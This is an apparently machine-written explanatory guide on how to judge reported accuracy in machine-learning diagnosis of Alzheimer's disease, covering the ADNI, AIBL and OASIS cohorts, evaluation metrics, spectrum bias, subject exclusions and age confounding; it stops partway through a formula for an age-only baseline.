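# Judging Reported Accuracy in Machine-Learning Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease

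## Alzheimer's classifiers, their data and how accuracy is measured

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to impair daily life. Clinicians diagnose it from interviews, cognitive tests, brain scans and, increasingly, laboratory measurements of amyloid-beta and tau, two proteins that accumulate abnormally in the brains of people with the disease. Since about 2006, researchers have also published many computer models that attempt the same diagnosis. Most are built with supervised learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program receives many examples, such as brain scans, along with each person's clinical diagnosis, and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses. The researchers then run the finished model on other people and count how often it agrees with the clinicians.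 Many studies report agreement above 95%.

### Stages of the disease

Biological changes precede symptoms by many years. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review of 278 studies, Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026) put the first abnormal amyloid readings in spinal fluid at 20 to 25 years before symptoms, and early brain shrinkage at 15 to 17 years. Measurable impairment typically appears only three to five years before a clinician diagnoses dementia.

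Machine-learning studies divide this continuum into groups. Controls are people whom clinicians class as cognitively normal. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) show a measurable decline, usually in memory, but still manage daily life independently. Patients have Alzheimer's dementia, which most authors abbreviate as AD. The abbreviation can be confusing because "Alzheimer's disease" also names the underlying biological process, which a person can have without dementia. Aisen, Donohue and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*, recall that their project, the field's main source of data, treated "AD" and "dementia" as synonyms in its early years. They also report that 10% to 20% of people aged 70 or over have MCI, and that in most studies 10% to 15% of people with MCI progress to dementia each year.

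Two instruments measure how far someone has declined. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short cognitive test scored out of 30, where higher is better. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a clinician's judgement, where 0 means no dementia, 0.5 very mild, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe. The clinician grades six areas of functioning, including memory, to reach this rating, and the sum of those grades gives a finer score from 0 to 18. Fowler, Rainey-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fifteen Years of the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle (AIBL) Study*, rated everyone in their cohort using cognitive tests, questions to the participant and information from a relative or treating doctor.

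Controls and people with MCI have similar average MMSE scores. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (Samper-González, Burgos and colleagues, 2018) analysed scans from 1,628 people. Their mean MMSE scores were 29.1 for controls, 27.6 for MCI and 23.2 for AD. The 1.5-point gap between controls and MCI is smaller than the standard deviation within the MCI group, 1.8 points.

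### The classification tasks

Most studies train a classifier to distinguish two groups, most often AD patients and controls. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, found that 25 of the 32 neural-network studies they surveyed made this comparison, and nine compared MCI with controls. Comparing AD with controls has the least clinical value, since doctors rarely need help telling a healthy volunteer from someone with established dementia. Pellegrini, Ballerini and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia*, a review of work from 2006 to 2016, treated such comparisons as a first test of whether a method is feasible.

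Separating stable from progressive MCI matters more to patients and is harder. The model must predict from first-visit data whether a person will progress to AD, so the definitions of "stable" and "progressive" depend on the length of follow-up. Samper-González and colleagues set it at 36 months. Of 640 people with MCI in one of their samples, 167 progressed to AD within that time and 342 did not. The other 131 were not followed long enough to be classified as either.

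Some classification tasks are much harder than others. In the review by Pellegrini and colleagues, most accuracies were 80% to 100% for AD against controls, 60% to 90% for MCI against controls, and 50% to 85% for stable against progressive MCI. A coin toss gives 50% on any two-way task. The newer studies reviewed by Menezes and colleagues still typically reached only 70% to 85% on the harder tasks. An accuracy of 80% can therefore be poor or very good, depending on which groups are compared.

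Other studies sort people into three or four classes, such as controls, MCI and AD, or controls, early MCI, late MCI and AD. The "early" and "late" labels come from a memory test, on which people with early MCI score about one standard deviation below the norm for their education and people with late MCI about one and a half. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy with three classes and 25% with four, and reported accuracy also falls as classes are added. Valliani and Soni (2017), whose figures Wen and colleagues tabulated, reached 81% when separating AD from controls and 57% when separating controls, MCI and AD.

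### What the models receive and what they do with it

The most common input is structural MRI, usually T1-weighted, which shows anatomy and therefore atrophy, the loss of brain tissue. A scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, each with a brightness value. One scan from the Australian cohort has 160 slices of 240 by 256 voxels, or nearly ten million values, while a typical study has a few hundred people. Before training a classifier, researchers usually remove the skull from the image, adjust its brightness to a common scale and align it to a standard brain.

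Researchers then choose how much of the scan to use. Some reduce it to a list of regional measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex or the volume of the hippocampus, which is essential to memory. Others use the whole volume, small three-dimensional patches, or one preselected region. Still others cut the volume into two-dimensional slices and treat each slice as a separate image. This lets them reuse networks already trained on ordinary photographs and get many training examples from one scan, though all of those examples come from the same brain.

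Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer. An FDG tracer shows how much glucose each part of the brain consumes, which falls in AD. Other tracers bind to amyloid or tau. Samper-González and colleagues found FDG PET more accurate than T1-weighted MRI on every task they tried. Cognitive scores, such as the MMSE, are much cheaper to collect, but clinicians also use some of them to make the diagnosis. In the review by Menezes and colleagues, just over a third of the studies combined more than one type of data.

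Their review also found an almost even division between classical machine learning (139 studies) and deep learning (134), with one method dominant in each. On the classical side it is the support vector machine. Each person becomes a point in a space with one axis per measurement, and training finds the flat boundary that separates patients from controls with the widest margin, tolerating some points on the wrong side. With measurements x₁ to xₙ, the simplest version computes

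score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means "patient" and a negative score "control".

The deep-learning counterpart is the convolutional neural network, which works directly on the image. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the scan and records how strongly each position matches a simple pattern, such as an edge. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones and so detect larger shapes, and a last layer converts the result into a probability for each class. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the clinician's diagnosis and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over many passes through the data. Researchers do not have to decide in advance which regions matter, but the model is very flexible and can fit accidental features of the people in the training data.

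### The main cohorts

Much of the field works on a few public collections of data.

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2004 as a North American public-private partnership under Michael Weiner, to find measurements that drug trials could rely on. By 2024 it had enrolled 2,482 people, of whom 913 were cognitively normal, 1,132 had MCI and 421 had dementia on entry, according to Aisen and colleagues. It holds repeated MRI and PET scans, spinal-fluid measurements, genetic data and cognitive tests. Its participants average 16 years of education, and 88% are white. Its recruiters applied criteria close to those of a clinical trial.

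The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) started in 2006 in Melbourne and Perth, with funding from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Fowler and colleagues counted 2,359 participants. Staff reassess them every 18 months with cognitive tests, blood samples and lifestyle questionnaires, and many also have MRI and PET scans. Of the first 1,112 participants, 768 were cognitively normal, 133 had MCI and 211 had AD.

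OASIS, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, comes from Washington University in St. Louis and its Knight Alzheimer's Disease Research Center. Its releases differ greatly, so the number after the name matters. *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* (Marcus, Wang and colleagues, 2007) describes the first release, OASIS-1, which contains MRI from a single session for 416 people aged 18 to 96. Of these, 100 had very mild to moderate AD, and there is no MCI group. OASIS-3 pools data from 30 years of the centre's projects and covers 1,378 people aged 42 to 95, with 2,842 MRI sessions and more than 2,100 PET scans.

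The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) gathers standardised records from the research centres that the US National Institute on Aging funds. Its dataset is by far the largest of these collections, but it is mostly clinical. NACC's *High-Quality Neurological Research Data* lists more than 54,600 participants and 204,000 visits, with structural MRI for about 12,000 people.

Studies use these cohorts very unevenly. Menezes and colleagues found ADNI in 160 of 278 studies (58%) and OASIS in 20, while NACC and AIBL each appeared in fewer than five. In the earlier literature, Pellegrini and colleagues found that 119 of 144 comparisons (83%) used ADNI data. They decided against statistically pooling the results in a formal meta-analysis because so many of the studies shared participants. A dozen papers reporting 90% accuracy on ADNI are therefore weaker confirmation than a dozen reporting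 it on separate groups of people.

### Dividing the data and counting the errors

A model can score perfectly on the people it learned from by fitting their individual peculiarities, so researchers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, and the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step or when to stop. They should use the test set only at the end, to measure the accuracy they publish.

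Small cohorts leave few participants to spare for a separate test set, and half of the 278 studies reviewed by Menezes and colleagues used k-fold cross-validation. In the five-fold version, researchers split the participants into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the results. If they also use those five test results to choose the model's settings, the average is too high. Nested cross-validation prevents this by tuning the settings on a second round of splits inside each training portion, but only 11 of the studies used it. About 4% of the studies tested a model on a separate cohort.

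Each person in a two-way test falls into one of four counts. True positives (TP) are patients whom the model labels as patients, and false negatives (FN) are patients whom it labels as controls. True negatives (TN) are controls with the correct label, and false positives (FP) are controls whom it labels as patients. The usual measures follow:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the correct label.
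- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of controls with the correct label.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP), the share of everyone with the correct label.
- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. With more classes, it is the average of the shares correct in each class.

If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have AD, a model that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right about the 900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 90%. But its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% labels 80 patients and 765 healthy people correctly. Its accuracy is lower, at 84.5%, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 82.5%.

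The second model also produces 135 false alarms, so only 80 of the 215 people it flags (37%) have AD. This share, the positive predictive value, falls as the disease becomes rarer in the group tested, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Real cohorts differ enough in make-up for this to matter. The table shows the results of applying the "healthy for everyone" rule to the controls and AD patients whom Samper-González and colleagues selected from three cohorts.

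| Cohort | Controls | AD patients | Accuracy of "healthy" for everyone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 418 | 342 | 55% | 50% |
| AIBL | 442 | 72 | 86% | 50% |
| OASIS-1 | 93 | 100 | 48% | 50% |

An accuracy of 86% would therefore be worthless on this AIBL sample but respectable on the other two. Wen and colleagues marked accuracy as over-optimistic wherever one class was less than half the size of the other. But Menezes and colleagues found almost the same median accuracy in balanced studies (89.6%) and imbalanced ones (88.8%). Their comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, so imbalance may still have raised the accuracy reported in a particular study.

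All of these measures depend on the threshold score above which the model classifies someone as a patient, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four controls score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the patient has the higher score in eleven of the twelve patient-control pairs, for an AUC of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the model misses one patient and mislabels one control, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 87.5% without changing the model. A high AUC can therefore accompany a mediocre accuracy, and tuning the threshold on the test data will make the accuracy look better than it is.

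The fewer people a model is tested on, the less precise its measured accuracy. If a model labels 90 of 100 people correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. Nearly a third of the comparisons in the review by Pellegrini and colleagues involved 150 people or fewer, and differences of two or three percentage points between studies that small mean little.

Chance variation of that size cannot explain the spread in published accuracies. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, collected 44 deep-learning studies and found accuracies from 66% to 99% among similar networks and datasets. The highest accuracies came from studies where information from the test data had most likely reached the training stage.

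## Check how patients and controls were chosen

If researchers test only people who are easy to tell apart, the reported accuracy will be high even if they kept test data out of training, and it may not hold in a clinic. Doctors mostly need help with people who have noticed memory lapses, score slightly below average on cognitive tests, and may have Alzheimer's disease, depression, a thyroid disorder or no illness. Many studies include few such people. Readers can find out how few by checking how people entered the study and whom the researchers left out of the analysis.

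### Case-control designs and spectrum bias

Most comparisons of AD with controls use a case-control design. Researchers recruit people already diagnosed with AD (the cases) and, separately, people whom clinicians have found healthy (the controls), then test whether the model can tell the two groups apart. The alternative is to take everyone who comes to a clinic with a given complaint, run the model on all of them and establish their diagnoses independently. According to the teaching text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, case-control studies tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice, because they do not begin with people of unknown status.

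In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many medical tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One cause they identified was that the original evaluations covered too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, a problem doctors now call spectrum bias.

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use a simulation to show how the mix of people tested affects accuracy. Each person has a true value on a continuous scale and counts as ill above a threshold. The test measures that value with some error. Errors often change the result for people near the threshold but rarely for people far from it, so accuracy depends on how many people are near it. With 20% of the simulated population ill, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%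 when the values formed a single hump, compared with 98% and 99% when they formed two separate humps. Researchers can create the two-hump pattern by taking patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

Epidemiologists have estimated the size of this effect by comparing 218 published evaluations of medical tests. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

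Evaluations that compared known patients with a separate control group had odds ratios about three times as high as evaluations in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in the clinic has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that to 48 would raise both measures to about 87%. A later analysis of 487 other studies found a larger factor, 4.9, for severe cases against healthy controls, but only five studies had that design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Neither analysis was about machine learning for Alzheimer's disease, where the inflation could be larger or smaller.

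### Who can enter ADNI, AIBL and OASIS

ADNI chose its groups to be distinct, and the protocol for its first phase adjusts the criteria "so that the three groups do not overlap". The table shows the main criteria. In the story-recall test, people repeat details of a short story after a delay, and the maximum score is 25. The cut-offs are lower for people with less than 16 years of education.

| | Controls | MCI | AD |
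|---|---|---|---|
| Memory complaint | None | Yes, confirmed by a relative or friend | Yes, confirmed by a relative or friend |
| MMSE | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–26 |
| CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Story recall, 16 or more years of education | 9 or more | 8 or less | 8 or less |
| Clinical judgement | No significant impairment | Daily life largely preserved, no dementia | Meets the 1984 criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease |

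These rules leave gaps between the groups. A graduate who complains of memory trouble but recalls ten details of the story is excluded from the controls because of the complaint and from the MCI group because of the score. People like this do consult doctors. ADNI later recruited some of them as a separate group with "significant memory concerns", but Samper-González and colleagues left that group out because it exists only in the ADNI 2 phase.

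The protocol also excludes people with most of the conditions that doctors have to distinguish from Alzheimer's disease. It rules out people with Parkinson's disease, dementia caused by multiple strokes, a brain tumour, epilepsy or a serious head injury, and anyone whose MRI showed an infarct. It also rules out people with recent major depression, alcohol abuse, or clinically significant abnormalities in vitamin B12 or thyroid tests, as well as residents of skilled nursing facilities. Each participant needed someone who saw them often, typically for ten hours a week, and could come to every visit. The accuracy of a model trained and tested on this sample therefore doesn't show how well it can distinguish Alzheimer's disease from the excluded conditions.

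Such criteria can involve a lot of screening. According to the protocol, ADNI took its MCI criteria almost unchanged from an earlier drug trial, whose staff handled over 54,000 phone calls and saw 2,400 people in clinics before enrolling 769. About 16% of the trial's participants progressed to AD each year.

ADNI's admission criteria also changed between phases. The next phase, ADNI-GO, admitted people whose memory scores were only about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations below normal. "MCI" therefore covers milder cases in a study that pools several phases than in one that uses only the first, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

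AIBL's recruiters set looser boundaries than ADNI's. About half of AIBL's controls reported memory complaints. In the sample that Samper-González and colleagues drew, 27 of the 442 AIBL controls had a CDR above 0, compared with one of 418 in ADNI. MMSE scores ranged from 6 to 29 among AIBL's AD patients and from 18 to 28 among ADNI's. AIBL's controls are probably harder to recognise than ADNI's, while some of its patients are easier.

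In OASIS-1, the diagnosis depends only on the CDR, and anyone scoring above 0 counts as having AD. Someone with a CDR of 0.5 is therefore always an AD patient in OASIS-1, but could be in either the MCI or the AD group in ADNI. Of the 100 AD patients in OASIS-1, 70 have a CDR of 0.5, compared with 165 of 342 (48%) in ADNI and 31 of 72 (43%) in AIBL.

These proportions alone can change a model's sensitivity. If a model detected 95% of patients with a CDR of 1 or more but only 70% of those with a CDR of 0.5, its sensitivity would be 83% in ADNI (0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 95%), 84% in AIBL and 78% in OASIS-1. A study should therefore report how severe its patients' dementia was, and preferably give sensitivity for each CDR level.

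### Exclusions made after recruitment

Researchers who download a cohort usually exclude more people before training. Bloch and Friedrich (2021), in *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection in Alzheimer’s disease data sets*, give an unusually complete count of these exclusions. They wanted to separate stable from progressive MCI, so they started with everyone who had MCI at the first visit.

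| | ADNI | AIBL |
|---|---|---|
| People in the downloaded data | 2,250 | 858 |
| MCI at first visit | 1,031 | 144 |
| Removed: no later diagnosis | 124 | 97 |
| Removed: diagnosis later reverted | 101 | 7 |
| Removed: no first-visit MRI | 78 | 12 |
| Removed: image processing failed | 9 | 0 |
| Left for analysis | 719 | 28 |

They kept 70% of ADNI's MCI group and 19% of AIBL's.

The reverted group contains people who improved from MCI to normal and people whose diagnosis of AD did not last. Rye, Vik and colleagues note in *Predicting conversion to Alzheimer's disease in individuals with Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2022) that MCI can disappear when doctors successfully treat a physical or psychiatric illness that caused it. A doctor cannot know at the first visit whose diagnosis will revert, so a clinic could not apply this exclusion. The exclusion's effect on accuracy depends on which people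 it removes. Someone who briefly met the criteria for AD is a borderline case and hard to classify. Someone who returned to normal may have looked healthy from the start, so a model might easily have classified them as stable. If a model were right about 90% of the 719 people and half of the 101 whose diagnosis reverted, its accuracy over both groups would be 85%.

Studies also lose patients whose scans the software cannot process. *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Bloch and Friedrich, 2022) used a program to measure brain regions on scans of controls, MCI and AD patients. The program failed for 29 of 1,729 people in ADNI (under 2%) but for 76 of 688 in AIBL (11%). These failures are unlikely to be random, since movement during the scan and unusual anatomy both make such measurements harder. A clinic cannot exclude these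 patients. If a model were 90% accurate on the 612 AIBL scans that the program could process, counting the 76 failures as wrong answers would lower its accuracy to 80%.

Some studies also require repeated attendance. Rye and colleagues kept only people with MCI who had attended at least three visits and had at least three MRI scans, although their model used only data from the first visit. They then removed 30 people with missing values. Requiring three visits excludes people who stop attending earlier, for instance because they have become too ill.

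Not every paper gives enough information to make this count. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 92 studies and found that they reported sample sizes inconsistently. A trustworthy paper has a flow chart from the full cohort to the final sample, with a number and a reason at each step.

### Which people count as stable

The definition of stable and progressive MCI is itself a selection rule. The table compares three that researchers have applied to ADNI.

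| | Stable MCI | Progressive MCI | Stable / progressive | Share progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samper-González and colleagues | Followed for at least 36 months, no AD by then | AD within 36 months | 342 / 167 | 33% |
| Bloch and Friedrich (2021) | MCI at every later visit, any length of follow-up | AD at some later visit, not reversed | 400 / 319 | 44% |
| Rye and colleagues | MCI at every visit, at least three visits | AD at some later visit | 357 / 321 | 47% |

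The same person can be labeled differently under different rules. Someone who develops dementia after five years is stable under Samper-González and colleagues' rules and progressive under Bloch and Friedrich's. In the 2021 sample, people in the progressive group were diagnosed with AD 5 to 138 months after their first visit.

Follow-up can also be too short to show who is stable. One person in Bloch and Friedrich's stable group had their last diagnosis only 4.7 months after the first visit. If 16% of people with MCI progress each year, as in the earlier drug trial, someone followed for six months has about a 35% chance of progressing in the next two and a half years (1 − 0.84^2.5). Some people labelled stable will therefore progress later, and if a model correctly recognises their disease, the prediction will count as an error.

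The errors that Rye and colleagues describe fit this explanation. Their two models had an accuracy of about 75% in cross-validation, and 66% and 68% on a separate test set of 139 people. The better model labelled 20 of the 74 stable people as progressive. On average, those 20 recalled 1.2 words from a list after a delay, compared with 5.9 for the stable people it labelled correctly, and they had smaller hippocampi. Rye and colleagues suggest that these 20 people might have received an AD diagnosis given more time, and acknowledge that the study did not control for how long people took part.

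A fixed window of 36 months removes much of this ambiguity, but it excludes everyone who left the study earlier. It also matters whether researchers use the same window for both groups. If a study labeled people progressive only if they developed dementia within a year, and stable only if they still had MCI after five years, it would exclude everyone in between, and its accuracy would be high for the same reason as in a case-control study.

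### Choosing training subjects automatically

Removing people who are hard to classify from the training data is a legitimate way to improve a model, as long as no one is removed from the test group. Bloch and Friedrich (2021) tried this with a method called Data Shapley. They divided their 719 ADNI subjects into 467 for training, 108 for validation and 144 for testing, and also tested on 28 AIBL subjects. The inputs were 33 brain volumes, age, sex, three cognitive scores and the number of copies of ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of AD.

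The method takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the people who produced it. Let V(S) be the validation accuracy of a model trained on a set of people S. The value of person i is

φᵢ = the average of V(S with i added) − V(S)

over all the orders in which people could join the training set, where S is whoever joined before i. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no training data, 60% with only Anna, 58% with only Ben and 62% with both. Anna adds 10 points if she joins first and 4 if she joins second, so her value is 7. Ben adds 8 or 2, so his is 5. Together the values make up the whole gain of 12 points. Simply removing one person at a time would give Anna 4 and Ben 2, and leave half the gain unexplained. With 467 people there are far too many orders to try, so Bloch and Friedrich sampled random ones and stopped each when extra people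 barely changed the accuracy.

They then removed the people with the lowest values and used the rest to train two kinds of model built from many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. They used the validation set to choose how many people to remove, 134 for the random forest and 133 for XGBoost. The last column of the table shows the result of instead picking the number that gives the best score on the test set.

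| Model and test set | All 467 trained on | Lowest-valued removed | Change in points | Number removed chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ADNI | 62.64% | 66.25% | +3.61 | 68.82% |
| XGBoost, ADNI | 62.01% | 65.90% | +3.89 | 68.47% |
| Random forest, AIBL | 61.79% | 60.36% | −1.43 | 65.36% |
| XGBoost, AIBL | 60.00% | 61.79% | +1.79 | 66.43% |

Always guessing "stable" would have been right for 55.6% of the ADNI test set. The ADNI gain is equivalent to about five of the 144 people, and it appeared with both kinds of model. In AIBL, one person accounts for 3.6 percentage points and both changes were smaller than that, so the evidence for a benefit outside ADNI is very weak.

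Choosing on the test set always produced a better result, even when people were removed at random. Bloch and Friedrich removed 449 people at random, trained on the remaining 18, and obtained 67.01% on the ADNI test set. This was a larger gain than Data Shapley gave without selection on the test set. They described these best-case results as optimistic and did not rely on them.

Selecting the test subjects would distort the reported accuracy far more than selecting the training subjects. The model with 66.25% accuracy was right about roughly 95 of the 144 people tested and wrong about 49. If the researchers had removed the same proportion of test subjects as of training subjects, about 41 people, and the model had been wrong about all of them, the same model's accuracy would have been 95 out of 103, or 92%. In practice, the model would not be wrong about everyone removed, but it would be wrong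 about many of them, because the method assigns low values to people who do not look typical of their group. The lowest-valued person in the stable group was 65.7 years old, had two copies of ApoE ε4 and did badly on memory tests. A random forest trained without the low-valued people wrongly gave this person an 80% probability of progressing.

Duraisamy and colleagues, whose work Bloch and Friedrich summarise, also removed outlying subjects, using clustering. In a sample of 509 ADNI subjects, they reported 98.6% accuracy in distinguishing AD from controls and 95.4% in distinguishing MCI from controls. Most studies reach 60% to 90% on the second task. These figures are meaningful only if the outliers were kept in the test data.

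### Education, ethnicity and sex

Even without explicit exclusions, volunteers differ from the patients a clinic sees. *Baseline FDG-PET Brain hypometabolism as a predictive biomarker of cognitive decline* (2026) reports that ADNI recruited mainly through academic medical centres and that its participants were mostly white and well educated. Rye and colleagues describe them as motivated. Education affects cognitive scores, so ADNI sets different memory cut-offs for different amounts of schooling. A model that uses raw scores and was trained on few people with little schooling may mistake such people's low scores for signs of disease.

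ADNI is too small to show how accurate a model is for most ethnic groups. If 12% of its 421 dementia patients are not white, that is about 50 people from several groups, and a 20% test set would contain about ten of them. If a model correctly identified eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 49% to 94%. A model with an overall accuracy of 90% could therefore perform much worse for these patients, and reanalyzing a single test set of that size would not reveal it.

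Sex is easier to check, because every large cohort includes many men and women, and it can also bias a comparison directly. In the OASIS-1 sample of Samper-González and colleagues, 73% of controls but only 59% of patients were women. A rule that labels every man a patient and every woman a control would have a sensitivity of 41%, a specificity of 73% and a balanced accuracy of 57% without using a scan. Differences in age can help a model far more, particularly when the controls are young adults. Researchers can match the groups by sex to test for its effect, and should report sensitivity and specificity separately for men and women.

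### When strict selection is justified

Strict selection is useful in a cohort built to find measurements for drug trials, as ADNI was, because a participant whose memory loss came from a stroke or depression would only add noise. Trials also need enough participants to progress to AD. At a progression rate of 16% a year, about 41% of an untreated group will have AD after three years, compared with 22% at 8% a year. ADNI took its criteria from a drug trial that had set its memory cut-offs partly to ensure an adequate rate of progression.

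Clear groups also suit the first feasibility test of a new method, and they reduce but do not eliminate wrong diagnoses in the training data.

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and testing a diagnostic tool on the population in which doctors will use it. ADNI is close to that population for a model that selects participants for drug trials, so accuracy measured in ADNI is a fair estimate. A model for memory clinics instead needs a sample of consecutive patients with the same complaint, including those whose diagnosis was difficult, whose scan was poor or who later improved.

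## Check whether age separates patients from controls

If the controls in a study are much younger than the patients, a model can score well by estimating age. Healthy ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain, so an 80-year-old's scan differs from a 25-year-old's in many of the same ways whether or not the older person is ill. Age is then a confounder, meaning that it differs between patients and controls and lets a model separate them without detecting the disease.

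Marcus and colleagues measured this shrinkage in OASIS-1 by calculating the share of the space inside each person's skull taken up by grey and white matter. Among the 316 people without dementia, age accounted for 75% of the variation in that share, and the decline was already measurable between ages 18 and 30. Patients had less tissue than healthy people of the same age, but ageing and disease both reduce it. *Age Correction in Dementia* (Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller, 2011) cites a study by Franke and colleagues in which a program that estimates age from MRI estimated patients with mild AD to be about ten years older than controls.

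### An age rule applied to OASIS-1

OASIS-1 is the clearest case of age separating patients from controls. All of its patients are 60 or over, while more than two-thirds of the people without dementia are under 60. Researchers still use the dataset, including in two studies from 2026.

| Age | Without dementia | With dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 138 | 0 |
| 30–59 | 80 | 0 |
| 60–69 | 25 | 15 |
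| 70–79 | 35 | 48 |
| 80–89 | 30 | 32 |
| 90 or over | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Marcus and colleagues took the scans from earlier studies at Washington University, which had recruited a disproportionate number of young adults. They gave the full clinical assessment, which produces the CDR, only to people aged 60 or over. For younger people, a technician only asked about their medical history. A researcher who treats a missing CDR as 0 adds up to 218 young people to the controls, while one who drops incomplete records excludes them. If a paper describes its controls only as "the OASIS-1 controls", readers can't tell whether the researchers included these young people.

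The table below gives the results of the rule "anyone aged 60 or over has dementia", which needs no scan.

| People tested | Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 416 | 60 or over means dementia | 100% | 69% | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| All 416 | "Control" for everyone | 0% | 100% | 76.0% | 50% |
| The 198 aged 60 or over | 60 or over means dementia | 100% | 0% | 50.5% | 50% |

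Balanced accuracy usually protects against a misleading score when one class is much larger, but here it makes the age rule look good because the rule separates the two groups by age, not by disease. The age rule's plain accuracy is close to that of calling everyone healthy. Age alone also ranks people well in the full dataset of 416, with an AUC of about 0.85, but the AUC is only 0.52 among those aged 60 or over. Both figures count two people in the same ten-year age band as a tie.

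Young controls inflate the score of a real model as well. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the 218 people under 60 and is right about a share *a* of the 198 older people. Its overall accuracy is then

accuracy = (218 + 198*a*) / 416

A model that correctly classifies about 80% of the older people would have an overall accuracy of 90.5%. Readers can also reverse the formula to find the lowest accuracy on older people consistent with a reported accuracy for all 416.

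| Reported accuracy, all 416 people | Lowest possible accuracy, aged 60 or over |
|---|---|
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 89% |
| 99% | 98% |

Accuracy on older people is higher than this if the model also makes mistakes on young ones, but such mistakes are probably rare.

### One network, two groups of controls

Thibeau-Sutre, Brianceau and Burgos (2023), in *Generalization study of a deep learning classifier for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, tested a three-dimensional convolutional network on controls of different ages. Wen and colleagues had trained the network to separate AD patients from controls in ADNI, which has no young adults. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues ran it, without further training, on 30 people from OASIS-1: ten patients and ten older controls, both groups with a mean age of 79, and ten young controls with a mean age of 29. Seven of the patients had a CDR of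 0.5 and three a CDR of 1.

The network labelled nine of the ten patients as having AD. It gave the same label to eight of the ten older controls and to none of the young ones. Its accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the age of the controls.

| People included | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and young controls | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Patients and older controls | 11 of 20 | 55% |
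| All three groups | 21 of 30 | 70% |

The network's output correlated more strongly with age (coefficient 0.87) than with the MMSE or CDR, and did not correlate with sex.

The accuracy figures are rough because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from about 34% to 74%. But the difference between the two control groups is hard to attribute to chance. If age had no effect, the probability that all eight mislabelled controls would be in the older group would be below one in a thousand.

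It is less clear why the network failed. It may have responded to shrinkage in general and been unable to distinguish ageing from disease. Or OASIS-1 scans, which all come from one scanner model, may look different from ADNI scans and have pushed the output for all older people towards "patient". The correlation of 0.87 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the sample has a large age gap between the young group and the other two, so any measurement that differs between young and old brains would correlate strongly with age. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also mapped the voxels that most affected the output. The map highlighted the medial temporal lobe, which shrinks in AD, but also areas outside the brain.

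### Estimating an age-only baseline

The age rule for OASIS-1 is an example of an age-only baseline, the score that a model would get if its only input were age. Any study can report one, since every cohort records age, and it takes a few minutes to calculate. If the authors did not, a reader can often estimate it from the table of participants. When ages in both groups follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution,

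AUC of age alone = Φ( (mean age of patients − mean age of controls) / √(SD² of patients + SD² of controls) )

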